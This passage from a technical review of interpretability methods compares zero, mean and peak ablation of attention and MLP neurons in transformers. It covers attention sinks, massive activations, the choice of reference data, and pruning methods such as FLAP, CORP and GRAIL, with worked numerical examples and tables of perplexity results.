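Fesser and colleagues also found another kind of sink. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and replacing these with zero made little difference to the model's final representations of the image. The other group had value vectors of ordinary length and added a substantial shared vector at many positions, and removing this contribution changed the representations. This shared vector may differ from one image to the next, in which case it carries information and is not a bias. Fesser and colleagues tested only vision models, so the balance between the two kinds may be different in language models.

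Even a short value vector can matter, because the other tokens also contribute little to a resting head's output. If a sink gets a weight of 0.8 and its value vector is 0.2 times the typical length, its contribution is 0.16 times the typical length. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.2, so if their value vectors have typical length, they contribute at most 0.2 times that length, and less if the vectors point in different directions. The sink's constant contribution can therefore be about as large as the part that depends on the text, although both are small compared with the output of a head that attends strongly to one ordinary token.

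The direction of the sink's value vector matters too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B these vectors tend to point slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. The other tokens' vectors are slightly aligned with one another, at about 0.2. When a head gives many tokens a little attention each, their small contributions add up along a common direction, and the sink partly cancels the sum. Cunningham and Muça Cirone approximate the length of the head's output as

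‖o‖ ≈ √(α²s² + 2α(1 − α)g + (1 − α)²κ²)

where α is the attention on the sink, s is the length of its vector, κ is the average length of the others, and g is their average dot product with the sink's vector. Take s = 0.2, κ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2, so that g = −0.04. The output is then shortest at α ≈ 0.93, where its length is about 0.19. So in this example the head's output gets small but never reaches zero.

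They also tested whether the sink's contribution matters to the model's predictions. In layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, they gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero, leaving the others unchanged, and perplexity rose steadily. This experiment is useful for judging zero ablation because it directly removes only the sink's part, whereas zero ablation removes both the constant part of z and the part that depends on the text. To the extent that the sink's contribution is the same in every text, the rise in perplexity cannot come from lost information about the text.

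### Massive activations: when zero is disastrous

The most dramatic evidence against zero ablation comes from massive activations. Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the output of layer 2, where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model as usual. They repeated the experiment with each activation set to its average over 100 texts.

| | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five question sets |
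|---|---|---|
| Intact LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Four massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| The same four set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite value presumably reflects the limits of computer arithmetic. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The massive activations are nearly the same for every text. The largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations below the mean. These activations carry almost no information about the text, but later layers depend on their presence.

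These numbers are coordinates of the residual stream at a few positions, not attention neurons, and early MLP layers produce them. No attention neuron in the histograms described above has such an extreme offset, so we can't predict from this experiment what zeroing one would do. The experiment does show that a model can break down without losing appreciable information about the text, purely because a researcher chose zero as the replacement value.

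Later work found that the effect varies a great deal between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models, this time with the usual start-of-text marker. Some of their perplexities on WikiText were:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
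| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |

Mistral's perplexity corresponds to a loss of about 17 nats, far worse than guessing uniformly. OPT-6.7B, a larger relative of OPT-1.3B, was unaffected. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. The damage tended to be worse in models where massive activations appeared abruptly in the first few layers and stayed almost constant until the last few, but there were exceptions.

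Where a researcher inserts the zero also matters. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, zeroed extreme values at two neighbouring points in the MLP layers of several models. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing them just before the layer's final matrix left perplexity almost unchanged (4.37 compared with 4.36), while zeroing them just after that matrix raised it to about 1.3 million.

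This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply depends on its massive activations, because Raman and colleagues report that the earlier intervention stops them from appearing at all. Perhaps the earlier intervention removes a whole vector from the stream and leaves something like an ordinary token, while the later one deletes a few coordinates and leaves the rest of the vector. The later intervention would then give the later layers a much more unusual input.

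### Is zero arbitrary?

One argument that zero is an arbitrary replacement value applies to models with value biases. The value bias b passes through attention unchanged, so we can remove it from the value vectors and add W_O b to the attention layer's output instead, where W_O is the output matrix. The model's predictions stay exactly the same, but each attention neuron's activation shifts by its coordinate of b. Zero is then a different distance from the neuron's usual activations, so zero ablation can do a different amount of damage. A measure of a neuron's contribution should not depend on where a constant is stored. Mean ablation avoids this problem because the mean shifts with the activations.

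The other objection is that zero may lie outside the range of values the later layers received in training. For a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ, zero is |μ|/σ standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, zero is 5 standard deviations away, and the later layers may never have received a value close to it. The two-peaked neuron in RoBERTa could be a milder case, if zero falls in the dip between its peaks.

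Defenders of zero ablation can reply that such neurons are a minority. For a neuron whose activations have a single peak at zero, zero is about the most typical value, and the mean and the peak are nearly the same. Pochinkov and colleagues say it makes sense that zero and mean ablation work quite well, because most neurons are symmetric around zero. This seems right for one neuron at a time, but it is less reassuring when a researcher ablates many at once.

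First, small offsets can add up. The sink contributes a fixed vector across a head's neurons, so zeroing the whole head removes all of it at every position. If several heads in a layer write similar constants to the stream, zeroing them all produces a larger shift in the same direction.

Second, values that are typical of each neuron can be very unusual in combination. Suppose the 64 neurons of an OPT head were independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The length of their joint activation z would nearly always be close to √64 = 8, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A vector of 64 zeros has length 0, so the head would practically never produce it, even though zero is the most common value of every neuron in it. Real neurons in a head are not independent, and a head that rests on a sink produces short vectors, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. Mean ablation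 would have the same problem in this example, since the mean of every neuron is also 0.

If a head's resting state is attention to the first token, another way to ablate it is to force it into that state. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this to induction heads in GPT-2 small by forcing all of a head's attention onto the first token. Every z_i then equals the first token's value vector. In a causal model that vector cannot depend on later text, so if every text begins with the same marker, the method replaces the head's neurons with constants and is a total ablation. The unablated head comes close to producing these constants whenever it attends almost entirely to the first token.

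## Mean ablation and the choice of reference data

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference dataset. Pochinkov and colleagues call the method relatively common. It requires an extra pass through the reference data, and the result depends on which texts and positions go into the average.

### The mean and the deviation

Write μ for the neuron's reference mean. Any activation z then splits into two parts:

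z = μ + (z − μ)

A neuron with output vector w adds μw + (z − μ)w to the residual stream. The mean μ is the same on every text, so only the second term varies. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the second and leaves μw in place as a bias.

Only a neuron's deviation from its mean can carry information about the text. Suppose a neuron's value is 5.1 on half of the texts and 4.9 on the other half. Mean ablation and zero ablation both remove this difference, but zero ablation moves the residual stream roughly fifty times as far, by about 5w instead of 0.1w, where w is the neuron's output weight vector.

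*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites an argument of this kind by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and applies mean ablation to a transformer's first-layer heads. The transformer continues number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. With means from 1,000 samples, the model's mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads' outputs depend little on the input and that the heads are therefore less useful. The first conclusion is reasonable, although the error doubled. But it doesn't show that the heads are less useful, because the model may need their average output, which mean ablation preserves.

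Zero ablation has the opposite problem, since a large effect may come from losing the heads' average output. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed small groups of heads in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zeroing one group, which they had identified using trivia questions, reduced the model's scores on four mathematics and science benchmarks from between 18.6 and 66.2 to 0. We can't tell from this result alone whether the model needed what these heads computed from each question or only their average output.

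### Why the mean, and what it minimises

If a researcher holds the neuron at a constant c, the expected squared error is

E(z − c)² = σ² + (μ − c)²

where σ² is the neuron's variance. (The cross term disappears because deviations from the mean average to zero.) The error is smallest at c = μ, where it equals σ². Multiplying by ‖w‖² gives the squared error in the residual stream, so the mean is the constant that best reconstructs the neuron's contribution. Zero ablation adds a further μ²‖w‖².

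Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CORP*, a pruning method discussed below, give the version for a group of neurons. Let the columns of W_P be the group's output vectors, μ_P its means and Σ_PP its covariance matrix. The expected squared error from zeroing the group is

tr(W_P Σ_PP W_Pᵀ) + ‖W_P μ_P‖²

The first term is the error from mean ablation. The second is the squared length of the group's combined mean output, which can be larger or smaller than the sum of the neurons' separate squared offsets. Take two neurons with means of 0.3 and output vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Each has a squared offset of 0.09, for a sum of 0.18. Their combined mean output is (0.54, 0.18), with a squared length of 0.324. If the second vector pointed the opposite way, the two offsets would mostly cancel, leaving a squared length of 0.036. A layer of many neurons with small means can therefore have a large combined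 offset or almost none.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean does not guarantee the lowest next-token loss. In an earlier example, the mean was 0.4 but the best constant was 0.1, because the predictions were more sensitive to the neuron on some texts than on others. Even without such differences, the mean can do worse than zero when the activations are skewed. Suppose a neuron is at 10 on 5% of positions and at 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. The mean squared error is 4.75 for mean ablation and 5 for zero ablation, but mean ablation also shifts the activation by 0.5 on the 95% of positions where it was 0. If a shift of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.02 nats, and any shift of 9.5 or more raises it by 1 nat because the loss has levelled off, mean ablation raises the loss by 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069 nats on average, compared with 0.05 nats for zero ablation.

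### Which texts to average over

Researchers often study one task at a time and take the mean over prompts for that task. For example, a prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when the answer is the first name in the sentence, 1 when it is the second, and 0 on all other text. The activation then indicates both that a name comes next and which name it is. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the task mean is 2. If 1% of positions in general text are positions where such a name comes next, the mean over general text is 0.02.

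| Replacement value | Answer is the first name | Answer is the second name | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact neuron) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Task mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General mean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the task mean, the model can no longer use this neuron to choose between Mary and John, but it still receives the signal that a name comes next. With the general mean, it loses that signal too and might predict "the". The task mean makes sense only on the task's prompts, because on other text it would signal a name at every position. For next-token prediction on varied text such as the Pile, the general mean is the natural choice.

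Another option is to average over corrupted prompts, which are task prompts altered so that the original answer no longer fits. In the example above, the corrupted prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Ablation would then set a neuron that detects repeated names to its average value when no name repeats. An average over the original prompts would keep the repetition signal, since all of them contain a repeated name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses means over corrupted prompts to check its earlier zero-ablation results, on the grounds that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component.

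A task mean can preserve so much that very few components seem necessary. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 small with an algorithm that works from the last layer to the first, replacing one component at a time with its mean output over task prompts. If the KL divergence from the original predictions rises by less than a threshold, the algorithm removes the component permanently and keeps its mean as a bias. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the O in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With all MLP layers kept, the algorithm left 2 of the model's 144 attention heads, and the smaller model got every validation prompt right.

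An earlier manual analysis found eight heads for this task. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small contributions of some of those heads and partly to the choice of ablation, since a head that matters under resampling may be replaceable by its mean. The means might, for example, preserve a general signal that a capital letter comes next. So the two remaining heads are those the model needs to tell one acronym prompt from another, and the constants that replace the other 142 may still contribute to its predictions.

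### Which positions to average over

A neuron has an activation at every position, so a researcher can compute one mean over all positions or a separate mean for each. Pochinkov and colleagues' formula gives a single mean per neuron. For tasks with short prompts, Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, using 20,000 samples.

Using a separate mean for each position preserves anything that depends only on position. If a neuron's activation were the position number divided by 100, separate means would reproduce it exactly and the ablation would have no effect, whereas a single mean would remove the position signal. In prompts built from a template, a word's role also depends on its position. For example, the repeated name always appears in the same place. Separate means therefore preserve more of the information the task depends on. They are harder to use on ordinary text, where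 the same position can hold any kind of word.

Means computed separately for each position can leak information about individual prompts. Li and Janson point out that when prompts differ in length, fewer of them reach the later positions. If only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, which identifies the prompt. Averaging together the positions that few prompts reach would reduce this problem.

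If every text begins with the same marker, a causal model's activations at the first position are the same on every text, so they carry no information about the text. Li and Janson therefore leave the first position unchanged, even when they use zero ablation elsewhere.

A single mean over all positions would overwrite a neuron's constant value on the marker. Suppose a neuron is always at 1.0 on the marker and averages 0.1 at the other 99 positions of each text. The overall mean is 0.109, so mean ablation changes the neuron's value on the marker by 0.891, even though a constant value carries no information to delete. Because many heads attend mostly to the first token, this change could affect predictions throughout the text, and all of that damage would be spoofing.

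The number of samples usually matters less than these choices. With n independent activations, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is σ²/n, so the reconstruction error rises from σ² to σ²(1 + 1/n). For 1,000 samples the increase is 0.1%. But activations at neighbouring positions are not independent, so 1,000 tokens from one article give a much less accurate estimate than 1,000 tokens from different texts.

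### When zero and mean ablation agree

Zero and mean ablation differ by the vector μw, so they should give similar results when the means are close to zero. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared them in seven language models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). They tested each model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences covering 67 grammatical phenomena, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each phenomenon, they ablated the 1% of units whose activation magnitudes differed most between the two kinds of sentence. These units were coordinates of the residual stream at each layer's output, not attention neurons.

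They then correlated the drops in accuracy under zero ablation with those under mean ablation. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the means had magnitudes of about 0.00001 to 0.0001. GPT-2's means often differed significantly from zero.

The correlations support zero ablation less than they seem to. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the replacement value as the mean over all units in all layers, taken at the last token of the grammatical sentences, which seems to be one number for every unit rather than each unit's own mean. If so, "mean ablation" in the five models set every ablated unit to almost exactly zero, and its results could hardly differ from those of zero ablation. Individual units can still have large means when the overall average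 is tiny. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested Mistral-7B v0.3, the same model in which zeroing a few massive activations destroyed the predictions while setting each to its own mean did no harm.

The results of zero and mean ablation differ more clearly in their control experiment. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61%, and zeroing random units lowered it by 1.68%. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.88% and 5.82%, so the gap between selected and random units shrank from about 6 points to 2. Most of the extra damage to random units probably occurred in GPT-2 and Gemma, since switching from zero to the mean barely changed the replacement value in the other five models.

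García-Carrasco and colleagues also found a large difference between zero and mean ablation in GPT-2 small, using each component's own mean. On the acronym task, their algorithm could remove at most about 20% of the parameters (not counting the embeddings) with zero ablation before accuracy fell rapidly to zero. With mean ablation, a model that kept two heads and every MLP layer was 33% smaller and still fully accurate, and one that kept three heads and six MLP layers was 66% smaller and 83.6% accurate. They suggest that zero is more likely than the mean to push later components outside their usual range of inputs. They ablated whole heads and MLP layers, whose offsets can be much larger than those of a single neuron.

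### Pruning with a bias

Engineers who prune a unit and store its mean output as a bias are carrying out mean ablation permanently. An and colleagues do this in their method FLAP. For attention, the inputs to the pruned matrix W_O are the attention neurons. FLAP first computes each neuron's mean over N calibration samples and L positions:

X̄_j = (1/NL) Σ_n Σ_k X_{n,j,k}

It then adds this bias to the layer's output:

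B₀ = W((1 − M) ⊙ X̄)

Here M is 1 for each neuron that FLAP keeps and 0 for each one it removes, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The bias is therefore the sum of the removed neurons' mean contributions. FLAP uses one mean per neuron for all positions because an ordinary bias has to be the same at every position.

To choose what to remove, FLAP gives each neuron a score:

S_j = Var(X_j) × ‖W_{:,j}‖²

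The second factor is the squared length of the neuron's output vector, so the score is the squared error that mean ablation would cause, σ²‖w‖². A neuron with a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and an output vector of length 1 scores 0.01. A second neuron with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an output vector of the same length scores 0.25. FLAP would remove the first neuron before the second, while ranking by activation size would reverse the order.

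In attention layers, FLAP removes whole heads. It standardises the neurons' scores within each layer and module, then adds up the scores in each head. This sum ignores correlations between neurons, which the group formula includes through its covariance term.

An and colleagues tested the bias by pruning LLaMA-7B to several sizes, with and without it. The bias lowered perplexity on WikiText, and the benefit grew as they pruned more of the model. This comparison isolates the bias's effect well, because FLAP uses the same scores to select which parts to remove in both cases.

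The rival method mentioned earlier, Wanda-sp, scores units by the size of their weights and activations, and adds no bias. An and colleagues' other tests on LLaMA-7B, all at 50% pruning, make it possible to break down its much larger gap to FLAP roughly by cause:

| Score | Share removed from each layer | Bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp's | Uniform | No | 366.43 |
| Wanda-sp's | Uniform | Yes | 84.79 |
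| Wanda-sp's | Adaptive | Yes | 34.09 |
| FLAP's | Adaptive | Yes | 31.80 |

The bias accounts for 1.46 nats of the 2.44-nat difference in loss, the adaptive allocation for 0.91 and FLAP's score for 0.07. These shares depend on Wanda-sp having removed the same proportion from every layer, as An and colleagues' description implies, and adding the three components in a different order could change them. Still, the bias seems to have helped far more than the new score did.

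The choice of calibration texts also made some difference. With half of LLaMA-7B removed, An and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 50.37% on seven question sets when they calibrated on C4, a collection of web text, and 48.33% when they used WikiText. On HellaSwag, one of the seven sets, accuracy was 52.14% with C4 and 43.68% with WikiText. The calibration data determines both the means and which units are selected, so the difference may not come from the means.

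A bias corrects the average error in a layer's output but not the error that varies with the text. In *COEC*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) removed the columns that FLAP's score selected, then compared FLAP's bias with a method that rotates and rescales the remaining weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the bias gave a lower perplexity with 10% of the columns removed (6.89 compared with 7.41) and with 20% removed (8.63 compared with 9.96), but a higher one with 30% removed (11.89 compared with 10.86). Across six Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, the bias did better on five at 10% and 20%, and on none at 30%. They attribute this change to the growing share of error that a constant cannot correct. On six Llama-2 and Qwen3 models, however, their method beat the bias at all three levels.

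### Reconstructing removed neurons from the ones that remain

Some recent pruning methods replace a removed neuron with a prediction based on the surviving neurons. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Yang's method CORP predicts the removed activations x_P from the kept activations x_S:

x_P ≈ B x_S + c, with B = Σ_PS (Σ_SS + λI)⁻¹ and c = μ_P − B μ_S

Σ_SS is the covariance matrix of the kept neurons, Σ_PS holds the covariances between removed and kept neurons, and λ is a small constant that keeps the fit stable. Substituting for c gives

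x_P ≈ μ_P + B(x_S − μ_S)

This formula gives the mean plus an estimate of the deviation from it. If the removed neurons are uncorrelated with the kept ones, B is zero and the formula reduces to mean ablation. Because the prediction is linear, CORP can build it into the remaining weights and a bias, so the smaller model needs no extra parts.

For example, suppose a removed neuron has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the only kept neuron has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If their correlation is 0.9 and λ is negligible, B is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.44. When the kept neuron is at 0.6, the prediction for the removed neuron is 0.4 + 1.44 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.12. The expected squared error falls from 0.64 under mean ablation to 0.64 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.12.

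In attention layers, CORP prunes only coordinates of the queries and keys, which changes the attention weights but removes no attention neurons. Zhang and Yang do not prune the value vectors because recovering them would require modelling the attention weights, the values and the output projection together. On OPT 1.3B, removing 30% of the MLP neurons raised perplexity on WikiText from 14.60 to 19.36, and removing 30% of the query and key coordinates raised it to 18.53. Doing both raised it to 25.41.

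Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply reconstruction directly to attention neurons in *GRAIL*. They record the activations just before the output projection, remove whole heads, and fit a linear map that predicts all the original activations from those of the remaining heads. They work through the layers in order and recompute the statistics on the partly pruned model. Recomputing them matters for any method that uses reference data, because pruning early layers can shift the means in later ones.

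Adding GRAIL to FLAP, which already includes a bias, lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText from 8.85 to 8.08 with 30% of the model pruned, and from 16.67 to 13.45 with 50% pruned. The remaining units therefore contained usable information about the removed units that the removed units' means could not supply. But when Tang and colleagues pruned 70% of the model using Wanda's scores, adding GRAIL raised perplexity on C4 from 509 to 2,127.

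In reconstruction, the replacement value depends on the text through the surviving neurons, so reconstruction is not a total ablation. The proof that no total ablation beats the best constant doesn't apply to it, and it can do less damage than any constant. The remaining damage comes only from losing the part of a neuron's signal that a linear map from the surviving neurons cannot recover.

Reconstruction is useful to an engineer who wants a smaller model, but it measures whether the remaining neurons can replace the ablated one, rather than how much that neuron contributes to the predictions. Suppose two neurons are always equal, at 1 on half of the texts and −1 on the rest, and have the same output vector w. Together they add 2w or −2w to the stream. Mean ablation of one neuron halves this signal, which may well harm the predictions. Reconstruction preserves the signal by doubling the weight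 on the other neuron, so each neuron would appear unimportant as long as the other remained.

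## Peak ablation: using a neuron's most frequent value

Peak ablation sets a neuron to the value it takes most often on a reference dataset. Pochinkov and colleagues proposed it after observing that the histogram of a neuron's activations often has one prominent peak. The choice between the peak, the mean and zero matters little for neurons whose activations are centred on zero, but it matters more for those whose activations are centred on another value, or usually stay near one value and occasionally move far from it.

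### The reasoning

The argument for using the peak has three premises. One is that every neuron has a default value, which it takes when the text contains nothing relevant to it. Attention sinks make this plausible, because a head can attend to the sink when nothing else is relevant, and so return to about the same output each time. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from outside attention layers, reporting that most, but not all, of the pre-activation neurons it examined have a default activation of 0. But some neurons may have no default. For example, every text has some degree of formality, so a neuron that tracks formality has no activation value that means the feature is absent.

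The argument also depends on the default being the most frequent value. This is likely if the neuron's features are rare, but it isn't guaranteed, because the peak also depends on how tightly the values cluster. Suppose a feature is absent at 80% of positions, where the activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the other 20%, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If both distributions are Gaussian, their peak heights are proportional to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.1 = 2. The histogram therefore peaks at 2, the mean activation when the feature is present.

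Peak ablation also assumes that the default value disturbs later layers least. Those layers received it more often than any other value during training, and setting the neuron to it changes almost nothing at positions where the neuron was already near it. At other positions, however, the default can convey false information. If a neuron is active only inside quotations, its default indicates that no quotation is open. Inside a quotation, peak ablation could therefore lead the model to assign very little probability to a closing quotation mark, whereas a model that merely lacked the information would assign it more.

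### The algorithm and a worked example

Pochinkov and colleagues estimate the peak with a histogram:

1. Choose a bin width ε and divide the range of activations into bins, so that bin k covers y_k ≤ z < y_k + ε.
2. Run the reference dataset through the intact model and count how many of the neuron's activations fall in each bin.
3. Find the fullest bin, and set the neuron to its centre, y_k + ε/2, in every text.

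Suppose the activations are 0.57, 0.59, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.65, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.5. With bins of width 0.1 starting at 0, the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 holds two values, the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds five, and three other bins hold one each. The peak is 0.65, the midpoint of the fullest bin. The mean is 1.071, which lies in the gap between the seven small values and the three large ones.

With bins of width 1, the bin from 0 to 1 holds seven values, so the peak becomes 0.5, which is lower than all ten activations. With bins of width 0.01, every value has its own bin, so ten bins tie for fullest. The peak also depends on where the bins start. If bins of width 0.1 start at 0.05, the fullest one runs from 0.55 to 0.65 and the peak is 0.60.

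| Replacement value | | Activations within 0.1 of it | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 of 10 | 1.656 |
| Mean | 1.071 | 0 of 10 | 0.509 |
| Median | 0.635 | 7 of 10 | 0.699 |
| Peak, bins of 0.1 | 0.65 | 7 of 10 | 0.686 |
| Peak, bins of 1 | 0.5 | 2 of 10 | 0.835 |

Replacing activations with the peak value barely changes most of them but changes the three large ones a lot. Using the mean gives the smallest squared change, although it changes every activation by more than 0.4.

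Pochinkov and colleagues do not report the bin width they used. If bin edges fall at multiples of the width, as they do here, a neuron whose peak is exactly zero gets a replacement value half a bin above or below zero. This offset is small with narrow bins, but narrow bins make the counts noisy. For example, with 10,000 independent activations from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and bins of width 0.1, a bin centred on 0 should hold about 399 activations and one centred on 0.3 about 381. Each count varies randomly by about 20, so the fullest bin could easily be 0.3 away from the true peak. The mean of the same sample would typically be within about 0.01 of the true mean.

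### Hard cases

Suppose a neuron is near 1 after a singular subject and near −1 after a plural one, and the two are equally common. Sampling noise then decides which value peak ablation uses. If it uses 1, the neuron barely changes on singular texts, but later layers wrongly receive the singular value on all the plural ones. The mean squared change is about 2, compared with about 1 when the neuron is set to its mean of 0. Peak ablation could still do less damage if later layers work poorly with values between −1 and 1.

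No single constant suits such a neuron. Li and Janson suggest training several constants and using whichever gives the lowest loss on each text. If this does almost no damage, the neuron's only contribution is to sort texts into a few classes. *R-Sparse* (2025) used a similar method in MLP layers, keeping large activations and replacing each of the others with the midpoint of the interval it fell into. Using two intervals instead of one recovered the lost performance, even with 90% of activations replaced. In both cases the replacement depends on the text, so neither method is a total ablation.

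If a neuron's activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, all the bins are about equally full, so which bin is fullest is arbitrary. In the worst case, with bins 0.1 wide, the peak is 0.95 from the centre, and replacing activations with it gives a mean squared change of 1.24, compared with 0.33 for mean ablation.

A neuron's default value may vary with position. For example, it might be 0.5 at the first 40 positions of each text and 0.2 at the next 60. The peak over all positions is then 0.2, so peak ablation shifts the neuron by 0.3 at the first 40 positions even when it is at its default. Using a separate peak for each position would fix this, much as Park and colleagues use a separate reference mean for each position. But each position would then need its own histogram, which takes far more data to estimate than a mean.

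Peak ablation can set neurons to a combination of values that never occurs. Suppose one neuron is at 1 on nouns, another on verbs and a third on all other words, and each is at 0 the rest of the time. If the three kinds of word are equally common, each neuron's peak is 0. Peak ablation then sets the three neurons to (0, 0, 0), which never occurs because one of them is always at 1. Mean ablation gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which never occurs either but is closer to the real states, at a distance of 0.82 instead of 1. Finding the most frequent combination directly is not feasible for a whole head, because 10 bins for each of the 64 neurons in an OPT head would give 10⁶⁴ joint bins.

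This last problem is related to a more basic one. If we multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and multiply W_O by the inverse, the model's predictions don't change, but the head has different attention neurons, which can have different peaks. This wouldn't work for MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each of them separately.

For example, suppose a head has two neurons, whose values are (1, 0) at 40% of positions, (0, 1) at 30% and (0, 0) at 30%. Each neuron is usually at 0, so the peaks are (0, 0). An equivalent version of the head could instead use the sum and difference of these neurons. The sum is 1 at 70% of positions, and the difference is 1 at 40%, −1 at 30% and 0 at 30%. Both peaks are now 1, which corresponds to (1, 0) in the original neurons. Peak ablation of the whole head therefore gives a different result in each version, even though the two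 versions of the model are equivalent. Zero ablation of the whole head gives the same result in both versions, as does mean ablation.

### The peak and the loss-minimising constant

The peak is not guaranteed to be close to the constant with the lowest loss, because it depends only on how often the neuron takes each value, while the best constant also depends on how later layers respond. Li and Janson give conditions under which the mean is the best constant and note that the mean can be arbitrarily poor when the model is highly nonlinear, but they prove nothing comparable for the peak.

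Of all the bin centres, the centre of the fullest bin raises the loss least on average if an ablation has no effect at positions where it moves the neuron by less than half a bin and raises the loss by the same fixed amount everywhere else. This is because it leaves the most positions unaffected. The condition resembles the earlier case of a neuron that was usually at 0 and occasionally at 10, where the loss levelled off for large changes. In the ten-value example, if a change of more than 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 nats and a smaller one has no effect, peak ablation with narrow bins raises the loss by 0.03 nats on average and mean ablation raises it by 0.1.

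A model that relies heavily on a neuron when it is active reverses the order. Let a neuron be at 0 on 90% of texts and at 3 on the rest, and let the loss on each text be a parabola around the original activation, with a curvature of 0.1 on the resting texts and 0.9 on the active ones. The best constant is the curvature-weighted average of the activations:

(0.9 × 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 3) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1.5

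Replacing the neuron's value with the best constant increases the expected loss by 0.203 nats, compared with 0.332 nats for the mean (0.3) and 0.405 nats for the peak (0). Peak ablation increases the loss about twice as much as the best constant does, even though the peak is the neuron's clear default value.

Real neurons could be of either kind. In OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, peak ablation generally did slightly less damage than mean or zero ablation, but that comparison did not include the best constant.

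### Zero against the mean in image classifiers

An older experiment also found that the mean can do more damage than a more typical value. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fixed the values of a growing number of feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network gets by applying one filter at every location in an image, and measured how accuracy fell. In one version they set each element of these maps to zero, and in the other they set it to its own mean over the training set.

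Setting units to zero did significantly less damage, so Morcos and colleagues used zero in all their other ablations. They warned that clamping a unit to a value it rarely takes would probably harm performance drastically, but they did not discuss using its most frequent value.

The mode may nevertheless explain the result. Morcos and colleagues applied ReLU in every layer except the output. If a unit's input to ReLU is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its output is exactly zero half the time and averages 0.40. Zero ablation is then almost the same as peak ablation, while mean ablation keeps the unit slightly active on every image. The mean would still have a lower squared error than zero (0.34 compared with 0.50), so minimizing squared error would give the wrong constant here.

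This explanation is an inference, and others are possible. For instance, averaging each element over many images produces a blurred map, which later layers may handle badly for reasons unrelated to any single element's most frequent value. Repeating the experiment on units whose most frequent value isn't zero could separate the explanations. The result is also more relevant to OPT's MLP neurons, which use ReLU, than to attention neurons.

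### Later work

Peak ablation has had little influence so far. It appears to have no published replications or direct criticisms, and later comparisons leave it out. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists zero, the mean and resampled values as the three replacements in common use. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) replaced attention neurons with zeros, means, resampled values and Gaussian noise, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, the mean and values from an alternative input. Even Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) did not use it in *Modularity in Transformers*. They ranked MLP neurons by average absolute activation, which measures distance from zero rather than from the peak.

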